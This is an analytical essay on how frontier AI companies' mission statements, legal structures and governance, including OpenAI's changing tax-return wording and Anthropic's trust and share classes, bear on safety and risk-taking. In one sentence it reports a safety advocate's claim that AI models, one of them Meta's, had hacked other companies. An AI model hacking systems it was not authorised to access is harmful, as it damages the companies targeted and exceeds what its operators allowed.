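# Mission framing in technology organisations and its effect on priorities and risk-taking

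## What a mission is and how it could affect risk

A mission statement is an organisation's short public account of why it exists. Most companies describe what they do for customers, but frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, usually describe what they will do for humanity. They appeal to that purpose when they explain how they raise money, whom they hire and when they release a model. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the purpose changes any of those decisions and whether it makes a company more careful or less.

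OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives its mission on its *About* page as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, governs OpenAI's for-profit arm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls itself an AI safety and research company. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The mission of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

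Other companies word their purpose differently. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three aims: to spread life to other planets, to find out what the universe is really like and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building "personal superintelligence for everyone", according to *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The start-up Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

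These missions are all transformative, meaning that they promise to change the condition of humanity as well as serve customers. Mission framing means presenting an organisation's choices as required or justified by its mission. SpaceX does this when it tells investors that AI "accelerates" its plan to settle other planets. A mission might affect an organisation's risk tolerance, which is how likely and how severe a harm it will accept in return for what it hopes to gain. It might also affect safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people notice, report and act on danger. A company whose stated risk tolerance is low can still run large risks if its engineers have learned to keep quiet about bad test results.

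### Slogans, commitments and legal purposes

Missions vary in how tightly they bind a company. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the motto had no legal force, and critics accuse Google of abandoning it. The motto is a slogan that names no act Google must perform, so nobody can establish that Google has broken it.

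A published commitment is more specific than a mission. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Outsiders could in principle check whether OpenAI kept this promise, but OpenAI would decide which rivals count as value-aligned, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

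A legally binding purpose is written into the document that creates the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, and its certificate of incorporation contains the phrase about humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic says this gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects alongside stockholders' financial interests, for instance when deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The clause allows directors to hold back a dangerous model and gives them a legal defence against angry shareholders if they do, but it does not require them to hold it back. The experts Ortutay interviewed also said that Anthropic has wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society.

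A mission's wording alone is a poor guide to how strongly it binds a company. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds them "remarkably similar", although Google's parent Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation and OpenAI and Anthropic have public benefit structures.

### Huge stakes, distant success, no yardstick

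Transformative missions tend to share three features that matter for decisions about risk. The first is the size of the stakes. Safe Superintelligence calls its task the most important technical problem of our time. SpaceX tells prospective shareholders that it does not want humans "to have the same fate as dinosaurs". In the prospectus it filed before its November 2026 share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

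When stakes are this large, a cost-benefit calculation can depend on very small changes in probability. Suppose an action's total expense and harm is C, and the person deciding believes it raises the chance of a good outcome worth V by a small amount Δp. On a simple expected-value view, the action is worth taking when Δp × V is greater than C. If V is the survival of eight billion people, a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, which is enough to justify a great deal of expense, overwork or present danger. A colleague who believes the same action makes the odds one in a million worse will conclude by the same arithmetic that it is a disaster. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, so no data will settle the disagreement.

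Companies also adjust how they describe the stakes to suit the audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same prospectus, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Neither reading is strong evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, since a prospectus is partly a legal shield and companies have reason to list in it anything that might later hurt shareholders.

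Success is also far off, although the technology may well be close. Zuckerberg expects people to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and Safe Superintelligence says it is "within reach", but the results that missions promise, such as a long-term benefit to humanity or cities on other planets, could take generations to confirm. Until then, a company can describe almost any setback or compromise as a step towards its mission, and there is no date by which it must admit failure.

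Finally, progress is hard to measure. SpaceX can report that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, but it can't measure how far it has extended the light of consciousness. OpenAI has a similar difficulty because it describes AGI in two ways. Its Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while its *About* page describes it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and a system could meet one description well before the other. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while safety "always remains ahead", which assumes that someone can measure safety and capability on the same scale. When managers can't measure progress towards the real goal, they are likely to base decisions on the numbers they do have, such as revenue, users and benchmark scores.

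### How "benefit humanity" supports both speed and delay

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that AI companies seem to agree on serving the public but do not agree on what this requires. They borrow the legal scholar Mike Feintuck's description of the public interest as an "empty vessel" that people fill with whatever values they like. They therefore consider the important questions to be procedural: who decides what benefits the public, how people resolve disagreements, and how decision-makers account for their decisions.

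In an invented case, a company has finished a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. Its testers ask for eight more weeks because they do not yet know whether the model's safeguards will stop criminals from using it.

The managers who want to release now can appeal to humanity's benefit in each of their arguments. They could say that defenders could start repairing hospitals' and banks' systems tomorrow. Zuckerberg similarly argues that wide access to such abilities will make systems more secure, and that restricting them centralises power. The managers could add that sales would pay for further safety research, and that a company that falls behind loses influence over how others behave. OpenAI's Charter says that safety advocacy without cutting-edge capabilities "would be insufficient", and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate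 Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

The testers can appeal to the same mission to argue for waiting eight weeks. Criminals need only one unrepaired hole, and eight weeks is a short time if the benefit will last for centuries. The testers could also cite the same Charter, in which OpenAI worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

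Both sides in this story are sincere, and both read the mission correctly. They disagree about facts (how fast defenders can repair systems, what rivals will do in the next eight weeks) and about how to weigh a probable benefit now against a less probable catastrophe. The mission doesn't settle either disagreement. The public argument is similar. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by saying that human flourishing requires governments to pause advanced AI development. He pointed to at least three recent occasions when AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies.

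A mission this open to interpretation could still matter a great deal through the people who interpret it and the habits they form around it. Its effect might differ between companies.

### Routes from mission to conduct

The most formal route is control of the company. A purpose in the founding documents can determine who appoints directors and what they may lawfully consider. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, elects part of the board. Recruitment is less formal and may matter more. Safe Superintelligence offers applicants "an opportunity to do your life's work", and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists a "mission-driven culture" among the company's core strengths. People who respond to such appeals probably differ from those who do not. They may care more about safety, or be surer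 than most that someone has to build the technology.

A mission may also affect budgets by giving managers a reason to fund work that earns nothing, such as safety research or a rocket to Mars. It may directly affect how people reason about risk, either because they factor huge stakes into their calculations or because they feel a need to hurry. SpaceX, for example, states that the arrival of AI "intensifies the urgency" of its mission. An employee who believes that the work is good for the world might take more care over it, but the same belief might also lead to moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing, or being associated with, something good.

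The last way a mission could affect risk is through the treatment of people who object. Anthropic tells its staff that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions" and that none of them are bystanders. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe could cite those words to challenge a vice-president, who could equally cite them to treat the objection as a failure of commitment to the shared purpose.

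### The problem of proof

Because companies choose their own missions, any link between mission and conduct is hard to interpret. Founders who worry about dangerous AI will probably write a mission about safety and also hire safety researchers. The safety mission and the safety hiring would then appear together even if nobody at the company read the mission. This is plausible when founders control the company. Musk held 84.3% of the votes in SpaceX before its share offering, so SpaceX's choices may reflect his wishes whatever its mission is. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to largely run that company through a special class of shares for as long as enough of them stay.

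Money is another rival explanation. Fortune (2025) argued that, despite the talk of superintelligence, Meta's real mission was still to improve the products that hold people's attention on its platforms, where advertising brings in nearly all its revenue. Mission and money can be hard to separate. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion of capital spending into AI and $1.1 billion into its space business, and its filing describes AI both as a way to speed up the mission and as a market with significant opportunities.

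Competition may also lead companies with the same rivals to act alike, whatever they believe. Lévesque compares companies with different legal structures and concludes that all of them resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". Her comparison is evidence about the effect of structure, but it cannot isolate the effect of the mission because the companies she studies have very similar missions.

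Better evidence would come from situations in which the mission and its rivals predict different conduct. The table gives an example for each route.

| Route | Conduct that might reflect the mission | Another explanation | Evidence that would help separate them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Directors delay a profitable release | They feared lawsuits | Directors overrule both founders and investors, and record the stated purpose as their reason |
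| Recruitment | New staff say they came for the mission | The pay and prestige are exceptional | Applicants turn down a better-paid offer for the same work elsewhere |
| Budgets | Safety teams receive a large share of computing power | Safer models sell better | The share holds when computing power runs short |
| Reasoning about risk | Managers cite the mission to justify a launch | They had already decided to launch | Managers set the conditions for launch in advance and keep to them under pressure |
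| Personal conduct | Staff cut corners, or take unusual care | Deadlines or temperament | An experiment assigns people at random to work with or without a stated good cause |
| Objectors | A critic of a launch loses their job | A genuine breach of confidentiality | The company treats the same breach differently when the person who commits it supports the launch |

Several of these tests look for a costly signal, an action that shows commitment because it would be expensive for a company that lacked it. A company gains when outsiders believe it is committed to safety, so an action separates committed companies from pretenders only if it costs a committed company less than that gain and a pretender more. Publishing a mission statement fails this test because it costs any company almost nothing. Delaying a valuable product can pass because a committed company values the lower chance of disaster,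 while a pretender only loses sales.

Occasions for such signals may be rare. If Anthropic's founders are right that safety and commercial success go together, most of the company's decisions will serve the mission and the shareholders equally well, so observers won't be able to tell which took priority. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit turns out to be costly.

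Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. If the founders follow through, that will be good evidence that they do not mainly want to be rich. It will be much weaker evidence about how much risk they will take, because a founder who plans to give a fortune away still has a reason to make it quickly.

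## How the wording of companies' missions has changed

Mission statements are easy to publish and almost as easy to change. OpenAI's nonprofit changed its own five times in the nine annual tax returns covering 2016 to 2024. American charities file these returns, which include a brief description of their mission, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, which makes them public. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the description has legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose and still deserves its tax exemption.

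### Nine tax returns

In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the good of all people, and described this work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The table tracks that phrase and the wording on safety through later returns.

| Year covered | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Other wording |
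| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Present | OpenAI wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Present | The sentence on open sharing is gone |
| 2020 | Same | Present | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Present | "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits" |
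| 2022, 2023 | As in 2021, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Present | No other significant change |
| 2024 | None | Absent | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Press accounts of these changes are unreliable. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that every OpenAI return before the last one contained "safely", but only the returns for 2022 and 2023 did. The word "safe" goes back to 2016, but until 2021 it described technology that OpenAI would help the world build. The headline's count is also off by one, since six versions make five changes. Willison's transcription of all nine returns is more reliable. It matches the original returns for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and copies of the data for other years on two websites about nonprofits' finances, Siviq (for 2016 and 2018) and Intellispect (for 2021).

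OpenAI strengthened the safety wording in its mission before removing it. In 2021 it stopped describing itself as a helper and said it would build safe AI itself, and a year later it added "safely" to the mission's main clause. The tax return with that change also lists ChatGPT among the year's achievements, so OpenAI made its most explicit promise of safety at about the time it gained a mass-market product.

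Each return is labelled with the year it covers, but OpenAI chooses the wording later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return for 2023, which has both phrases, on 13 November 2024. He signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which has neither, on 17 November 2025. Between the two signings, in October 2025, OpenAI restructured itself so that investors could hold ordinary shares in its for-profit arm. The same lag applies to the removal of the sentence on open sharing. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI signed the return for 2018 in November 2019, after it had set up a for-profit subsidiary and agreed to license technology to Microsoft.

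OpenAI also made a smaller edit further down the form, which has had less attention. In the return for 2022, it explained that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the return for 2023, it kept the legal duty but cut the explanation, a year before it made cuts to the mission statement itself. In the return for 2024, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" when it explains why it formed a Safety and Security Committee.

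The replacement wording had already appeared in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. For about seven years OpenAI had two public missions, one in its tax returns that included a promise about money and one in the Charter that did not. In 2025 it changed the tax return to match the Charter.

### The promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. This is a very unusual promise for a company, and OpenAI offered it as a way to avoid a rushed final race.

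The reasoning is that a race is dangerous mainly because each side fears losing it. Suppose OpenAI gives a careful rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 30% chance. If both keep racing, both have a reason to cut testing short. If OpenAI instead lends the rival its staff and computers, the rival can slow down with less fear of losing. The rival's 60% chance would meet the Charter's typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

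The promise covers only a rival that is ahead, so it places no limit on OpenAI while OpenAI leads. The trigger also depends on a judgement of the rival's values and a forecast of its success, and two honest forecasters could easily put the same rival's chances at 40% and 60%. Anthropic looks like an obvious candidate, yet OpenAI has kept competing with it. After Anthropic refused the US government unrestricted military use of its models in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War. None of this is a clear breach, because OpenAI may not think that Anthropic is close to AGI, or ahead, or value-aligned.

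In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI nevertheless cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as proof that it had structured itself to align its incentives with a good outcome. It has since removed the cap in its restructuring.

The clause's status is now unclear. Altman (2026) published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, setting out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission sentence is unchanged, but the document contains no promise to help a rival. The closest statement is under resilience, where Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure serious safety problems are sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work".

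This is a weaker promise than the Charter's, because Altman describes what he expects to happen without saying what would trigger it or to whom OpenAI would give way. But its scope is wider. It could apply while OpenAI is in the lead, which the Charter's clause never could, and it includes the possibility of halting the work, whereas under the Charter someone else would continue it. A reader who cares most about a pause might reasonably prefer the new text, if OpenAI were bound by it.

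OpenAI's Charter, including its clause about stepping aside for a safer project, was still on the company's website on 24 June 2026, two months after *Our principles* appeared. Altman does not mention the Charter in *Our principles*, so an outsider can't tell which document governs. Desmarais (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence in *OpenAI just changed its principles* by concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman does promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and OpenAI could easily honour that by saying plainly whether it has kept or dropped the clause.

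OpenAI has also begun to write about human control, a theme missing from all nine tax returns. In *Built for broad benefit*, a post online by June 2026, OpenAI wrote that powerful systems must remain safe and "subject to human control", and stated its mission immediately afterwards. The addition matters because people could lose control of a system that was still providing benefits. OpenAI does not specify which humans should have control, although in the same post it opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals.

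### When AGI was a contract term

For nearly seven years, the term "AGI" in OpenAI's mission also had commercial consequences. In July 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through the two companies' announcements.

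The clause served the mission because it would have kept the most powerful systems out of an ordinary commercial licence. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. The Charter's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", could not settle such a dispute because it neither lists the work nor provides a way to measure performance.

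The companies therefore wrote a different test into their 2023 agreement. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is much easier to apply than the Charter's, but it measures profit rather than ability. A company might earn $100 billion from systems well below human ability, and competition might hold down the profits of a system that could do nearly every job.

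In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, and it is hard to read it any other way.

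OpenAI and Microsoft tightened their definition of AGI, and later appointed judges to apply it, because Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and a contract it could enforce. Neither the rival that OpenAI promised in its Charter to assist nor humanity, the beneficiary of the mission, has such a contract. In the eight years since the Charter, OpenAI has not published a comparable test for its promise to them.

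### Anthropic's purpose and Google's motto

Anthropic has changed its wording less. In a companion note, Willison (2026) compares successive versions of the company's certificate of incorporation. In 2021 the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces the quoted phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

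The earlier text lists three kinds of improvement, and a critic could ask for evidence of each. The later one refers to a period of time instead, which makes it easier for directors to defend either a costly delay or a risky release as good for humanity in the long run. Neither version contains the word "safe", although both contain "responsibly".

Google's founders explained the motto "Don't be evil" in the letter that opened the company's 2004 prospectus, telling investors that Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Alphabet told employees in its code of conduct to "do the right thing". Google's own code still opened with the old motto until the spring of 2018, when the company removed it from the opening but kept it in the last line, next to an instruction to speak up about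 anything that seems wrong.

Headlines at the time announced that Google had removed the motto "Don't be evil". Later headlines similarly overstated how long OpenAI had promised to act "safely". In both cases the more demanding words got less attention. Shareholders could at least look for short-term gains that Google had given up, but nobody could check in the same way whether it had been evil.

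### Does deleting "safely" mean that safety matters less?

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits answer for their conduct, argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the deletions of "safely" and "unconstrained" from OpenAI's mission statement "explicitly signal" that the company now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He points out that the two words disappeared together as OpenAI was becoming a more conventional business, and that it faces lawsuits alleging that its products contributed to deaths.

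In a passage that Gioino quotes, OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity" and describes building safe AGI as its main means to that goal. A defender could add that "safely" was redundant, since a technology that causes a catastrophe does not benefit humanity.

That defence works for catastrophes but not for smaller harms. Whether something benefits humanity usually depends on its overall effect. A chatbot that gives useful medical advice to millions of people and dangerous advice to a few thousand may well benefit humanity, but few people would say that it does so safely. Deleting "safely" therefore changed the meaning of the mission, because the word limited how OpenAI could pursue the benefit and the new sentence contains no such limit.

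The deletion of "safely" may not reflect a change in OpenAI's priorities. Managers who had stopped caring about safety might have deleted the word, but they might equally have deleted it because their lawyers wanted one mission in place of two. The second explanation fits slightly better, because the new sentence comes from the Charter and "safely" still appears elsewhere in the same return. Anthropic's purpose also omits the word, and not many people have concluded from this that Anthropic is indifferent to safety, which is another reason not to rely on the word alone. A deletion is stronger evidence than an absence because somebody had to decide on it, but only a little stronger in this case, because OpenAI removed the whole paragraph at once.

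The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more telling, because the phrase described OpenAI's circumstances and had become hard to defend once outside investors owned much of the company. Even so, the wording changed long after the circumstances did. In its original application to the IRS, OpenAI wrote that it did not plan "any role in developing commercial products or equipment", as ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported. It set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. The phrase remained in six tax returns that OpenAI filed after creating the subsidiary, so anyone using the returns to date its turn towards commerce would have been about six years late.

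A company's wording and conduct can also change in opposite directions. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after it added "safely" to its mission and before it removed the word. Ebrahim acknowledges that this committee can halt a release. He also cites a report that OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team, which is better evidence for his view than the removal of "safely" because it concerns OpenAI's conduct.

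Ebrahim's stronger argument rests on the restructuring agreement, not on anyone's motives. Under the agreement, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide questions of safety and security, but the mission no longer mentions safety. A director who approved a risky product could say that it would benefit humanity overall, and a critic could not quote the mission in reply. All but one of the directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, which is supposed to oversee them.

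## How a mission is tied to ownership and control

A stated mission restrains the people who run a company only if someone else can hold them to it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Shareholders who dislike the results can vote against the directors, sue or sell their shares. OpenAI and Anthropic changed this arrangement because their founders expected shareholders to push for too much risk. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control, and Anthropic divided the power to choose directors between a trust and its founders.

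### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, directors must weigh stockholders' interests, the stated public benefit and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get, so directors can claim to have struck a balance whether they favour stockholders nearly always or only rarely.

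The duty matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis argued, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a PBC could have taken such doubts into account.

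Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, 2% of the company would have cost roughly $30 billion, whereas $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Listing therefore made it possible for a campaigning nonprofit with a modest endowment to sue Anthropic's directors. Members of the public who own no shares still cannot sue the directors for neglecting humanity's interests, although someone injured by a model can sue over the injury.

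Such a case is much harder to win than to bring. A court must accept the balance the directors struck if they were informed and had no personal conflict, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. If a board read its testers' request for eight more weeks of work, released the model anyway, and recorded its belief that faster repairs to hospital software outweighed the danger, a judge would almost certainly let the decision stand. Companies can also excuse directors from paying damages for striking a poor balance. A PBC must report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the report needs no outside audit.

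The same deference protects a cautious board. One commenter in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic's board could fire the chief executive, openly expect this to cost shareholders a great deal, and still win in court if it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. That is probably right, although courts have had few chances to test it. Few PBCs are publicly listed, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic.

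### Google DeepMind and xAI

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can sue them if they do not. No outside official enforces a mission in this way at an ordinary corporation such as Google's parent, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders therefore had little leverage after they sold their company to Google in 2014.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind relied on Google for its computers and salaries, and Google had no obvious reason to give up control of a laboratory it already owned. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI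 group. The founders' best chance of winning binding terms was probably in 2014, when Google still needed their agreement to buy the company.

Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own founding purpose. Nobody outside xAI had the power to object. PBC status lasts only as long as the people with the votes want to keep it, so it is weak protection against a controlling founder who changes his mind.

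### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic tried to solve this problem by separating voting rights from financial stakes. The table lists the share classes it had when it went public in November 2026.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors, though one seat needs further consent | None |
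| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary investors, including the co-founders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

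Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing voting control. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed its prospectus, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they owned about a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of that stake, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

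The founders must act as a group to use this power. When most of them cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, and the share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the board quickly.

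The trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic went public: the health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, so they will depend heavily on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

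In press reports, Zinner says the trust elects four of the seven directors and Ortutay says three, because they count one seat differently. The founders control the general vote, which fills three seats. The trust alone fills three more. It also nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to install or remove that person. Ortutay expects the founders to control that committee.

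Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's majority on the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors, so Amodei is allowed to serve on the committee.

Anthropic's trust is assured of less control over the board than the company first planned. The 2023 account from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a trust that would eventually elect three of five directors, a majority, without anyone else's consent. The trust can now be sure of electing only three of seven.

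### A disputed release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, but the trustees think its safeguards are too weak. The trustees cannot order a delay, because the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise, and the 2023 design entitled them to advance notice of certain important board decisions.

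They could next appeal to the directors, but the board might not have to vote, and if nobody calls a vote, management goes ahead. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he has seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release.

If the board does vote, and the trust's three directors want to wait while the other three want to release, the seventh director decides. Neither side can easily punish this director, since the trust needs the committee's consent for a removal and the founders' 50.1% does not apply to the seat. If the seat is filled, its holder may therefore be the most independent member of the board.

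A vacancy could favour the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that before the offering one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive could break ties. If the tie-breaking rule still applies, a committee controlled by the founders could refuse every nominee and leave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the deciding vote.

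The trustees could also replace any of their own three directors who sided with management, but this would take time and could not give them a fourth vote. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

The employees' Class E shares might matter in a longer dispute. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. According to loops, the earlier charter contained no such override. Loops assumed there was one in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Employees' votes are unlikely to settle a disagreement about an imminent release, but trustees who planned to replace several directors would have to consider whether the staff would back them.

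The founders are in a much stronger position when they are the ones who want to wait. Suppose they delay the model for six months and the share price halves. Holders of Class A shares can't outvote them, Amazon and Google have no general votes, and a lawsuit over the delay would face the same deferential standard as one from the other side. Only a board majority could overrule the founders, and the trust's three directors would need the seventh director's vote to form one.

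So the structure protects the founders' caution from investors very well, but it protects the public from the founders' mistakes much less well. Anthropic might reply that investors are the greater danger. In the prospectus, it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Frazier called the reliance on a few trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees.

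### OpenAI's profit cap and the November 2023 dismissal

OpenAI's earlier structure gave outsiders more formal power. When the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it kept full control and limited investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap determined who would receive an enormous windfall, but it did little to restrain the pursuit of ordinary profits. Until the investor in this example had made $1 billion, each additional dollar of return was worth as much to them as in any other company. The nonprofit's board was supposed to provide the restraint. Investors could not elect its members, and OpenAI's Charter described the organisation's primary fiduciary duty as one to humanity.

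On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The directors gave almost no further explanation. The New York Times reported that when executives warned that the decision could destroy the company, the director Helen Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her view had some legal basis, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose, and the company was only a means to that purpose.

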